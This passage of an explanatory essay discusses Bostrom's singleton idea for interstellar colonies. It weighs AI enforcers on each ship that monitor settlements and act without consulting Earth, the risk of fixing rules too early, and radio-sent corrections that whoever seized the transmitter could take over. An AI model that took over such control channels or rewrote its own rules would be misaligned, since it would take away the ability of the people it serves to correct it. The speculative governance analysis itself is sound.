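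Bostrom's definition allows many singletons to exist at once if they are too far apart to affect one another, but no single authority could then enforce a rule on all of them. People who want one rule to apply everywhere may therefore need to decide on it before anyone leaves for such distant places.

A civilization could try to send only settlers who sincerely accepted a common moral code. But Bostrom's mechanism would do little to keep distant settlements loyal, because star systems that barely trade have few rewards to offer one another. It might be safer to put an enforcer on every ship, perhaps an AI system that monitored the settlement's computers and weapons. The enforcer would have to act without waiting for advice from home, so its designers would need to decide in advance what counted as a violation.

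The designers might settle the rules too early. If they banned tormenting digital minds before anyone knew which programs could suffer, the settlers might live for thousands of years under a rule based on a bad guess. People on Earth could wait until they knew more, and if the galaxies will remain usable for billions of years, a century's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of that time. But waiting works only if nobody leaves early. To stop every group that could launch a ship, including the most powerful state, someone would need much of a singleton's power before anyone had agreed on the rules.

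If people must settle a rule early, a narrow ban is safer than a general plan for how to live. A ban that mistakenly protected programs without feelings would waste some computing, but it would leave settlers free to change their minds about most other things. A general plan could repeat its designers' mistakes in every part of life in every settlement.

People on Earth could also design each ship's enforcer to obey corrections sent by radio. A correction would reach a settlement 100 light-years away after 100 years, which might be soon enough for a rule meant to last millions of years. But anyone who seized the transmitter could rewrite the rules for every settlement, and settlers who asked Earth whether to trust a new rule would wait 200 years for an answer.
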